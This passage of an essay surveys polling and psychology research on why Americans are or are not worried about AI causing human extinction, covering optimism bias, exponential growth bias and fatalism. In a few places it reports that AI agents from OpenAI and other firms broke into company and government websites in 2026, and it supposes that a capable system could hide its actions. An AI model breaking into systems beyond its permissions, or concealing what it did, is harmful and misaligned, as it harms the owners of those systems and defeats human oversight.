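None of these surveys shows that using AI changes anyone's mind. Brancaccio could not tell whether using AI led people to trust it or whether keen users were already optimistic. Annenberg's two rounds offer slight evidence for the second explanation. Between them, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Non-users as a group became more negative and heavy users less negative, although overall opinion did not change significantly. We would expect this pattern if some people who disliked AI had stopped using it. If using AI does reassure people, it may not be because they learn more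 about it. "Use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge," said a researcher on Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which surveyed 5,154 adults.

### Sex, education and religion

The best test of how much these characteristics matter is a small study from October 2025, described by Travis M. in *What's scaring people about AI?* The website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible harms from AI, then tried to predict each person's average rating from a dozen traits. Women were slightly more concerned than men, and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned than those who did not. Education, income, age, religiosity, knowledge of AI and politics made no meaningful difference, though Travis M. suggested that concern about AI could still become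 politicized.

All the traits together explained 8% of the variation in concern, so knowing a participant's age, sex, income, schooling, faith and politics would only slightly improve a guess about how much AI worried them.

This is consistent with the wide party gap that AP-NORC found a year later, because a gap between groups can be large even when people within each group disagree a great deal. Suppose the two parties are the same size, and that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. Party then explains only about 5% of the variation in answers. If you knew that someone was a Republican, you could guess their answer just slightly better than by chance.

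The study is limited because its participants came from an online recruitment platform. Its average also covered worries ranging from scams to autonomous weapons, with misinformation at the top, so it is better evidence about worry in general than about fear of extinction. Larger polls also found modest differences between men and women. In December 2025, a Fox News poll found that women were more likely than men to favour slower development, and that worry had risen by 9 points among women in two years, compared with 7 among all voters. Income may matter somewhat more for fear of losing control. In the Fox poll of early March, 59% of voters from households earning under $50,000 were highly concerned that AI would take control of humans, 7 points above the average.

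### Other countries

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner, and little of it concerns extinction. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) summarised a study of 17 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 71% of people thought AI needed regulation. The countries differed widely in whether people believed that their government could provide it:

| Country | Confident in the government's ability to regulate AI |
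|---|---|
| China | 86% |
| India | 70% |
| Singapore | 60% |
| United States | 49% |
| Japan | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 45% |

An American and a Chinese respondent could believe the same things about what AI might do and still differ in how much it worries them, because only one expects the authorities to deal with it. Some of China's 86% may also reflect reluctance to criticise the government to a stranger. KPMG published the study in February 2023, before GPT-4 came out, and confidence may have changed a lot since.

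Britain, at least, seems to be moving in the same direction as the United States, judging by the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* (September 2026). But the age and party patterns described above are American, and there is no good reason to assume that young Indians or left-wing Germans have moved in the same way.

### Did the break-ins of summer 2026 change opinion?

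The break-ins by OpenAI's agents that came to light in July were not isolated. Pointer reported that by early October, agents from major technology firms had breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and multiple government agencies. In September OpenAI also cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. These events should have changed people's minds about AI, if events can do that.

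Polls show little sign of a rise in the share of Americans who think AI is developing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts it at 63% in February. A YouGov poll found 71% in May, but AP-NORC found 64% in late September, about the same as Pew's figure. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a side. This difference makes a hidden rise less likely, because Pew's figure would have been at least 63% if it had pressed undecided respondents to choose.

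The total could have stayed flat because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. Between YouGov's poll at the start of June and AP-NORC's in September, the share who thought AI was moving too fast rose from 71% to 76% among Democrats and fell from 66% to 54% among Republicans. Perhaps the break-ins alarmed people in both parties and the political argument that followed reassured Republicans. This is only a plausible reading, because the two pollsters used different methods.

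There is better evidence that fear of extinction increased, though probably not by much. In spring, YouGov found that 45% of Americans were concerned. In September, it found 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned, so if everyone else fell between those two groups, the national figure must have been about 48% or more. A three-point rise is within the margin of error, but moderates may well have been closer to liberals, in which case the rise was larger. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, which covers a poll of September 18–21, also reports growing worry.

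Opinion about AI can move fast. Between Annenberg's two rounds, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, although their view of AI's effect on the country barely changed. People are more likely to notice a nearby data centre, which may raise their electricity bills, than an AI agent breaking into a software company. Annenberg finished its second round on July 19, just before OpenAI's disclosure, so a third round with the same panel could show how many people changed their minds, and in which direction.

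## Why are some people confident that it will turn out well?

Even after the break-ins of summer 2026, roughly a quarter of Americans told pollsters that they saw little risk of AI destroying humanity or were not concerned about it. Their reasons differ, and one person may think superintelligence is impossible while another may think it is coming soon but will be harmless. Evidence that changes the first person's mind may not change the second's.

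### Five beliefs behind the calm

Some people may be calm because they think superintelligence will never come, or will come only long after they are dead. Others may expect that humans will be able to control it, or trust that someone competent will deal with the problem in time. Still others may agree that there is a danger but think the benefits are worth it.

The most direct evidence of people's reasons comes from 2023, when researchers asked 1,101 Americans, recruited online, to explain their view of the newly published Statement on AI Risk. Among the 342 who disagreed with it, the most common reason (36%) was that other problems, such as climate change, mattered more, which doesn't express confidence about AI. About 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. Another 9% thought people would keep control, often because they believed a machine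 can only do what somebody tells it to. The benefits of AI were mentioned by 9%, and just 3% dismissed the danger as science fiction. Many of those who answered "not yet" seemed to think this settled the matter, and did not say why the danger couldn't arrive soon. But the researchers had asked for a brief answer, so this omission is only weak evidence that they had no argument.

Polls of the general public come close to measuring each belief. In the Yahoo and YouGov poll of October 2025, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. But 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have agreed with both statements, which are hard to reconcile, so the 61% probably includes many people without a firm view. At most 37% expected humans to stay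 in control, and some of them may have been unsure.

Public First found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s. Only 23% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 44% had not known that leading labs were trying. In the Yahoo poll, however, 60% thought AI would probably help with problems like cancer and climate change. Many people expect AI to bring benefits, but far fewer seem to think those benefits justify trying to build a superintelligence.

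### The case for reasoned optimism

Optimists often start by pointing out that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have been wrong every time so far. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, concedes this in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. Nobody has time to investigate every such prediction, so it seems sensible to expect the next one to be wrong too unless it comes with unusually good evidence.

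Nobody could observe that a prediction of their own extinction had come true. If a thousand inhabited planets each developed a technology that killed everyone on half of them, people on the five hundred surviving planets could truthfully say that no prediction of their extinction had ever come true. People on all thousand planets could say the same if the technology were harmless. Survivors therefore cannot infer that they were safe merely from having survived.

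Some philosophers think this reply goes too far. In John Leslie's example, a prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Even if Leslie is right, surviving past dangers is weak evidence about a machine that nobody has built yet. Some predictions also failed because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, so the quiet New Year does not show that the warnings were foolish.

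By 2010, anyone could see that Yudkowsky's claim about nanotechnology had failed, because the technology had not arrived. This is a fair reason to trust his dates less, but not much of a reason to think that a superintelligence would be safe.

Optimists also point out that societies have adapted to frightening technologies before. Gallup's *AI* asked Americans whether AI was just the latest advance that humans would learn to use or something very different that threatened to harm them, and 49% chose each answer. Among daily users of generative AI, 71% chose the first answer, compared with 35% of non-users. In Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I*, the policy analyst Jim Pethokoukis explained that such fears recur because it is easier to picture a machine doing an existing job than to picture the new jobs it will create. This is a good argument about employment. But people usually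 adapted to past technologies by making mistakes and correcting them. Cars, for example, killed a great many people before anyone required seat belts. The argument works for superintelligence only if humanity can survive the first serious mistake.

The main question is therefore whether warning would come in time. Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, make the best case that it would. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded to the 2023 statement by asking how one species wipes out another. It can compete for the same resources, hunt the other species or alter its environment, and it need not be more intelligent. In the Late Devonian period, for example, the spread of plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction of animals. They argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its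 electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would presumably see this and protect humans, much as humans have reason to protect the plants that make their oxygen. That could change if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories, or if governments gave AI control of weapons of mass destruction, but people would see either development coming and could step in.

A strength of this argument is that power stations and mines are hard to hide, so the warning would not depend on the machine being honest. But depending on people only gives a machine a reason to keep them alive and working. It could still control them, as farmers control the animals they depend on. People might also carry on automating despite the warning, since each step would make somebody money.

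The events of summer 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI discovered what its agents had done while the damage was still slight, and it later cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns. Optimists expect errors to be caught and corrected in this way. But the safeguards had already failed, and a more capable system might have hidden what it had done. Richards and colleagues had also suspected that most AI researchers did not really believe in the danger, since few wanted to stop their research or have governments control it like nuclear weapons. That suspicion seems less convincing now that more than 1,200 employees of AI labs have asked for the means to slow down.

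### Optimism bias

Many people are confident without having considered any of this, and psychologists have several explanations. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, they thought good things were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad things less likely. Psychologists call this unrealistic or comparative optimism. According to *Do unbiased people act more rationally?*, people have this optimism about heart disease, divorce and railway accidents. It may help them cope with threats, but smokers who have it are less likely to quit.

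The effect can be substantial. *Motivational factors were more important than perceived risk or optimism for compliance* reports a survey of nearly 4,000 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. On average, they rated the risk to others 0.42 standard deviations higher than the risk to themselves. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating of other people's risk was higher than about two-thirds of the ratings people gave their own risk.

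Some of this optimism may come from the way psychologists measure it. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that a group can look biased even when every member is right. Suppose that 10 people in 100 will get a disease, so the average risk is 10%, and that each person knows whether they will get it. If researchers ask them to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3, 90 people correctly answer −3 and 10 correctly answer +3. The group's average is −2.4, which makes the group look far too optimistic. This problem disappears if researchers ask for each person's own risk as a percentage, because those answers average 10%.

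Weinstein's finding also applies poorly to extinction, because he measured whether people think they will do better than others, and extinction would kill everyone. The bias also tends to be weaker for events outside a person's control, according to a review cited in *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions*, and people outside AI research have very little control over superintelligence. The bias may be more relevant to lesser harms from AI. In spring 2026, more Americans told YouGov that AI would harm society (46%) than that it would harm their own lives (28%). Even that gap does not prove bias, since AI could harm society while leaving most individuals no worse off.

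Ordinary wishful thinking fits better, and some experiments on it concern AI. In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) asked 639 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with statements such as that computers and robots would be able to do most of today's human tasks by 2060. Average agreement was 4.16. It was 4.15 when the statements added a pleasant consequence, such as freedom to pursue one's passions, but fell to 3.66 when they added an unpleasant one, such as mass unemployment. People may have been rejecting what they did not want to hear, or they may have had sound reasons to doubt that automation causes mass unemployment.

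In another experiment, Meikle divided 802 people into two groups. One group compared the intelligence of computers with that of humans, the other with that of chimpanzees, and both said how fast computers were improving. He then showed them what their answers implied for 50 years' time, for example that computers would be 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Those who had compared computers with humans agreed with the result slightly less (4.29) than those who had compared them with chimpanzees (4.54). The difference was more than half a point among people who had chosen fast growth. This again suggests wishful thinking, though it is also easier to believe that a computer will outsmart a chimpanzee. Effects of this size could make some people calmer than they should be, but 53% of Americans still think that AI will probably destroy humanity.

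### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each period. People tend to picture it increasing by the same amount each time, so they underestimate its growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria described this exponential growth bias in 1975, in experiments that included forecasts of pollution. At least one much-cited early study of the bias has serious flaws, but later experiments have repeatedly found the bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics have it.

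Meikle shows how much people can underestimate compound growth. He asked people to guess, without calculating, how much $1 in a bank account would grow to. At 10% interest, 61% underestimated the balance after 20 years, and 79% underestimated it after 40 years. At 50% interest, everyone underestimated the balance after 40 years. The typical guess was about $135, and the right answer was about $11 million.

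Correcting the error can change people's views on policy. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans in March 2020 saw the spread of the virus as largely linear. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes the simple remedy, in which participants worked out the number of infections in steps instead of jumping to the final figure. Those who did so were more supportive of social distancing.

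Exponential growth bias may not explain why some people are unworried about AI. The University of Kansas reported Meikle's later work with Bryan Bonner under the headline *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, but when Meikle tested the idea directly in his dissertation, it failed. He expected ordinary people to predict a later arrival than experts had for machines that could do most human professions, but the public's median date for a 50% chance was 2040 and the experts' was 2045. For a computer that could pass for human in an hour's typed conversation, the public's median was 2030 and the experts' was 2040.

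Experts may also have expected AI to progress too slowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that skilled forecasters underestimated progress on two difficult AI tests in a 2021 contest and again in 2023, and that AI experts underestimated it even more. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, a slight majority of Americans said AI had developed faster than they expected. So people probably have underestimated AI, but that doesn't prove they misjudged a curve of its progress, because they may never have pictured one.

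The explanation also assumes that AI improves exponentially. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled human would need, and reports exponential growth since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, instead fitted METR's data with an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, and concluded that the steepest part had already passed. They meant mainly to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a forecast of their own. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* called the paper an amusing case of "exponential blindness". This was unfair, because the paper argues about which curve fits the data, but later results have not supported its conclusion. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put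 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its tests can measure, compared with roughly five hours for the company's Claude Opus 4.5 in January. Growth may still level off later, and someone who expects that for stated reasons is not showing a bias.

### Would the authorities let it happen?

PauseAI thinks that many people assume there are "smart people in charge" who will make sure everything is okay. It cites other disasters as evidence. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 although an engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had fought to stop the launch. On September 11, 2001, survivors of the World Trade Center waited an average of six minutes before leaving, and around a thousand people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks. These cases show that people are slow to accept that something terrible is happening,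 but not that anyone stayed calm about AI because of faith in the government.

Polls suggest that this faith is rare. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that two-thirds of Americans thought government policy probably or certainly would not do so, although Republicans were divided. In the detailed results (CBS News, 2026), 78% thought AI companies were trying to gain more power for themselves, more than the 71% who thought they were trying to advance science and medicine. Quinnipiac found little trust in the companies' leaders, and 58% told YouGov (2026) in February that they had little or no trust in AI.

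People can distrust the authorities in general and still assume that they would not let everybody die, just as someone who complains about the fire brigade still expects it to come when the house is burning. The CBS poll doesn't rule this out, because CBS asked about "appropriate" use, which covers much smaller matters. But the poll does mean that trust in officials can't explain much of the calm unless people trust them specifically in emergencies, and PauseAI offers no measurement of that.

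There is even less evidence for other supposed causes of complacency. Davies and Roy-Stang reviewed biases that might distort judgments about AI, including the tendency to think an event unlikely when no example comes to mind. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so people may underestimate the chance of one. But the same tendency could make someone who has just watched a film about killer robots too frightened. They propose experiments to find out which biases apply to AI, and until researchers run them, most of the list is informed guesswork.

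### What would change your mind?

Optimists can be biased and still be right, so it is more useful to ask what observation would change their minds. A reasoned optimist can answer. Richards and colleagues, for example, say they would worry about a fully automated supply chain or about AI in control of weapons of mass destruction. A complacent optimist may say that nothing would, or may never have considered the question. An answer such as "if it started killing millions of people" is of little use because the warning would come too late.

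The observation also has to bear on the disputed belief. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, expects human-level AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that a crucial disagreement between them is how much AI test scores mean, so a record score may reasonably leave Erdil's view unchanged. But anyone who was calm because machines only do what people tell them to should have had second thoughts in July 2026. Someone who relies on the government can name a law that it should pass by a certain date. Someone who thinks the benefits justify the risk is partly making a value judgment, so it is better to ask her how high the chance of extinction would have to be before she said no.

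Pessimists should also say what would count against their view, though this may be harder for them. Survival so far proves little, so they can always say that the disaster has not happened yet. Predictions with dates are somewhat easier to test. At a Yale meeting of chief executives in June 2023, 42% of the 119 who answered a survey said AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years, Reason reported. If humanity survives to 2033, that should lower confidence in their judgment, though they could reply that they only said it was possible.

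A better answer would name a discovery that ought to reassure pessimists, such as a way of reading a model's goals that reliably exposed bad ones researchers had planted. Without one, a pessimist can take any bad behaviour by a machine as proof of danger and any good behaviour as pretence. He may be right that a capable system would hide its intentions, but then its behaviour can't count as evidence for either side, and he has to say what else would.

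## Why do many who expect disaster do nothing?

Many people who expect AI to end in disaster pay it little attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely but did not list AI as a top issue.

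That leaves about 2% of voters who expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues, and about 4% who ranked it there without expecting extinction. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes both figures uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to how people ranked AI.

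A voter may care a great deal about three issues, and a pollster who allows only two will miss the third, so "don't care" goes too far. Ranking an issue is also different from acting on it, and evidence about action is thin. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an unsigned blog essay, describes a march of about 300 people through London on February 28, 2026. PauseAI, one of the organisers, called it the largest protest ever held about AI safety. The turnout doesn't show how many Americans have written to a senator, but campaigners would surely have advertised a bigger crowd if they had ever drawn one. The essay also notes that AI was not among the sixteen worries Gallup asked Americans about in March 2026, but this is weaker evidence because Gallup chose the list.

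People usually offer one of four explanations, which predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The belief is shallow | People who say they expect extinction plan their private lives like everyone else |
| The danger seems remote | Concern jumps when AI causes harm that people can picture happening to them |
| Other problems press harder | AI ranks higher among people with few money worries, and rises when other problems ease |
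| Nothing can be done | People act once somebody offers them a step that they believe would work |

### Shallow beliefs

A person who tells a pollster that extinction is likely may be reporting a passing impression, and the similar rankings in The Argument's poll are consistent with this. But political priorities are a poor test of belief, because someone who thinks politics is useless may rank AI low even if she is very frightened. Private decisions are a better test. The economist Joel Slemrod found in 1986 that Americans had saved less in years when the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of nuclear danger, stood closer to midnight, and he and Bruce Russett later found a similar pattern among individuals. Anyone who really expected AI to kill her within ten years would likewise have little reason to pay into a pension.

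Some people close to the technology do seem to be changing their plans. According to SmarterArticles, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. This suggests their fear is sincere, although rural property would not protect them from a superintelligence.

### Distant dangers

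Most people don't seem to think superintelligence is so far away that they can leave it to their descendants. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49% expect superhuman AI within five years. The institute campaigns on the subject, but *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* also reports that the median American adult expected superintelligence in five years. The median for human-level AI was five years too, so respondents may not have had a clear idea of what they were predicting.

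People who expect disaster may still see it as remote from their own lives. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 to rate the risks of AI on a five-point scale. For society, 48.6% chose one of the top two ratings, compared with 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. Extinction would kill everyone, so respondents who had it in mind should have rated the risk to themselves about as high as the risk to society. Many respondents were probably thinking of milder harms that they expected to fall on others.

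Jain and his colleagues at The Argument think the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affect their own lives. In their poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. If voters respond to superintelligence only after it harms them, they may respond too late.

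Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make a similar argument from psychology. People engage more easily with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, then jumped when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches measure curiosity better than worry, and the paper itself argues for campaigning on everyday harms. Still, the remoteness explanation predicts such a jump, because any parent can imagine this kind of harm.

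Trippenbach and colleagues also blame a reluctance to think about death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world. The theory has weaker support than they suggest, because 21 laboratories jointly repeated one of its classic experiments and failed to find the effect. It also does not easily explain why people rank AI below other deadly threats. War reminds people of death at least as strongly, yet respondents in the group's own five-country survey considered war a more important problem than AI.

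### More urgent problems

That survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Climate change, mental health and unemployment also ranked above AI. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that AI came 29th out of 39 issues for American voters, though its importance had grown more than that of any other issue. In the same poll, nearly two-thirds said their lives had become less affordable over the past year, and only one in four felt confident about their financial future. A family that can't pay its rent has to deal with that by the end of the month, but nobody knows how soon they need to deal with superintelligence.

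In the five-country survey, people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects. We might expect the reverse if money worries crowded out worry about AI. But that explanation could still be right, because a poor person can worry more about AI than a rich person does and still worry most about the rent. The finding does suggest that prosperity alone would not turn many people into campaigners.

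### "It cannot be stopped" and "I cannot affect it"

In an October 2026 Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Ron Theusch, the truck driver who feared for his job, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," and then added, "It's going to evolve." He was making two separate claims, that he can't affect what happens to AI and that AI will keep developing anyway.

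People can believe that superintelligence is inevitable without believing that their own efforts are useless, or the other way round. A voter may be sure that a treaty between the United States and China would stop superintelligence but think her letter to a senator won't affect whether the two countries sign one. An engineer may think somebody is bound to build it but believe his own work could make it safer. To change the voter's mind, a campaigner would have to show her that many letters together can make a difference. The engineer would need evidence that countries have given up technologies they could have had, and there is some. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, no human clone has been confirmed. But neither technology offered anything like the wealth and power that governments and companies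 hope to gain from superintelligence.

Some people find inevitability reassuring. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, told the same reporters that AI, once started, "progresses fast on its own", so its speed didn't really bother her.

Surveys suggest that many people feel personally powerless over AI. Pew Research Center found that 57% of Americans think they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, while just 13% think they have a great deal or quite a bit. Pew asked about everyday uses of AI, so its figures are only indirect evidence of how people feel about superintelligence. People also doubt the institutions that could act for them. CBS News found that most expect little of government policy, and the Los Angeles Times reported that about four in ten trust neither party on AI. Those who trust neither party may reasonably doubt that voting would help.

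Pollsters seldom ask directly whether people think superintelligence is inevitable. The nearest evidence comes from Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026), in which 1,087 Americans recorded spoken answers to open questions that spring. The main response to job losses was fear. Some people called for regulation, and a smaller share were resigned to a process they thought had gone too far to stop. These people raised the idea themselves, so more might have agreed with it if an interviewer had suggested it. But about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can demand what they don't expect to get, but this result suggests that the public hasn't given up. More people probably believe that they can't affect AI's development themselves than that it can't be stopped.

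### Who claims that AI is inevitable?

Companies have an interest in convincing people that nobody can stop AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, reports that industry witnesses often presented AI development as unavoidable. William Dally, a senior vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" because anyone could obtain the algorithms. This is a fair point about existing methods but less convincing about superintelligence, because the most advanced systems also need vast numbers of chips of the kind Nvidia sells, and governments can restrict those.

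The same analysis also finds the idea of inevitability in politics. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, argued that a pause was not feasible. Belief in inevitability can make a legislator's job easier, since nobody can blame him for failing to stop something unstoppable. But in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced models. Someone can consistently believe that AI will arrive whatever happens and that laws can affect how dangerous it is.

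*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) claims more broadly that rival accounts of AI, including warnings of extinction, all present its path as predetermined and so narrow the choices policymakers consider. Some warnings do present it that way, but campaigners for a pause argue that people can still decide not to build superintelligence.

Governments tend to claim that somebody else will build superintelligence first. When reporters asked President Trump on September 11, 2026 whether extinction concerned him, he said no, and that he worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". If Washington and Beijing each race because they expect the other to, both predictions come true, but only because of decisions that each could have made differently. Such judgments can also change quickly. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially,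 was untenable. By September he was calling on the industry to slow down.

### When frightened people see no remedy

Most of what psychologists know about frightened people comes from research on health warnings. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, in which a person who hears a warning makes up to two judgments. She first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems slight, she pays no further attention. If it frightens her, she then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether she could take it. If she thinks both are true, she tries to control the danger, for example by booking a cancer test. If she doubts either, she tries to control her fear instead, and may avoid the subject, deny the danger or get angry with whoever raised it.

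Under this model, therefore, people may do nothing either because they aren't frightened or because they are frightened but see no remedy. A list of useful actions will not move the first group, and a more vivid warning may make the second less willing to engage. PauseAI thinks that many people who take extinction seriously are in the second group, and compares their hopelessness to that of someone with a cancer diagnosis. It recommends writing letters, donating and joining protests, and says these have a real impact, but offers no measurements.

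Polls give this account mixed support. If fear led most people to deny the danger, few would tell pollsters that extinction was likely, yet 27% of voters did. Avoidance fits better, because people can admit the danger to a pollster and then put it out of their minds. But many people may never have been frightened. Only a quarter of the people Eom and colleagues surveyed gave AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to themselves. Witte's model predicts that the rest would mostly ignore a warning, whether or not it came with a remedy.

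Experiments support the model in part. In 2000 Witte and Mike Allen combined about a hundred studies and found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they offered a workable remedy, and caused the most defensiveness when they didn't. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues analysed only the handful of experiments that had varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people actually did. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

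Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a much larger analysis of more than 27,000 participants in 2015. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person who saw such a message scored higher than about 61% of those who saw a milder one or none. The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could do something and 0.21 when it did not. Tannenbaum's team found no conditions under which fear backfired.

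Warnings therefore seem to work less well on people who doubt they can do anything about the threat, but the evidence that warnings backfire on them is disputed. Most of the studies also concerned threats such as smoking or skin cancer, which people can protect themselves from individually. Nobody can do that with a superintelligence, so the relevant beliefs are whether a group could succeed and whether one has a useful part to play in it.

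### Fatalism about climate change

Climate change may be a better guide, because nobody can stop it alone either. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". In 2019, Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith used survey data from many countries and found that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or pay to limit it.

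Pessimism about other people has a different effect. In a 2019 study of Americans, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues found that people who doubted that humanity would do enough about climate change were more likely to support climate policies and to take political action. Those who thought that human action could not help, for instance because God or nature would decide the outcome, were less likely to do either. If the same holds for AI, a person can expect companies and governments to behave badly and still be willing to campaign.

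These correlations don't prove that fatalism causes inaction. The reverse could also be true, since someone who doesn't want to give up flying has a motive to decide that it is already too late. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly by trying eleven short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy text did the most to make people willing to share climate information online. But none of the interventions made people work harder at a tedious task that earned money for planting trees, and several made them work less. Frightening people may therefore get them to pass on a message but not to do anything more demanding.

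Climate change worsens gradually, so campaigners can truthfully say that every tenth of a degree matters. Partial efforts to reduce the risk from superintelligence can also help, by making extinction slightly less likely, but they may seem pointless because extinction either happens or it does not.

### How much difference can one person make?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one million people campaign for safety measures, and that together they reduce the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9%. If each of them gets an equal share of the credit, each has reduced the risk by one percentage point divided by a million:

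0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million.

The effect on a campaigner's own chance of survival is trivial. Slightly more than one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a one-mile drive to a campaign meeting would cancel the whole benefit. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 that self-interested people often leave such work to others because they will enjoy the result whether or not they helped to achieve it. A person could therefore sincerely expect extinction, feel no urge to deny it and still stay at home.

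The same reduction in risk applies to everybody else. Across eight billion people, 1 in 100 million comes to 80 expected lives saved. Even if each campaigner gave 100 hours, that would be nearly one expected life saved per hour, which few other uses of their time could match. Voters face similar odds. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. More than 130 million people voted anyway, many presumably out of duty or concern for the country.

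"Expected" means an average over possible outcomes. One campaigner's effort will almost certainly save nobody, and some people reject calculations that combine tiny probabilities with enormous stakes. The calculation also counts every death equally, even that of someone with only a year to live, and leaves out future generations, who could make the total far larger. Above all, the result depends on the campaign working. If a million people reduced the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, each person's share would be 0.8 lives, and if they provoked a backlash that raised the risk, that share would be negative.

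Assigning equal shares is another weak point. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that it is a mistake to divide a group's achievement by its number of members, because each person should ask what would have happened without her. Suppose a safety law passes only if at least a million people sign a petition. One person's signature then makes a difference only if exactly 999,999 others sign.

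If she thinks the number of other signatures is equally likely to be anything from 500,000 to 1.5 million, the chance that hers is decisive is about one in a million. Multiplying that by one percentage point again gives 1 in 100 million, so the simple calculation is right in this case. If she expects only 300 others, as on the London march, the chance that hers is decisive is practically zero. Signing is then worthwhile only if a small early campaign can draw in people who are waiting to see what others do.

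## Do people stay calm because others look calm?

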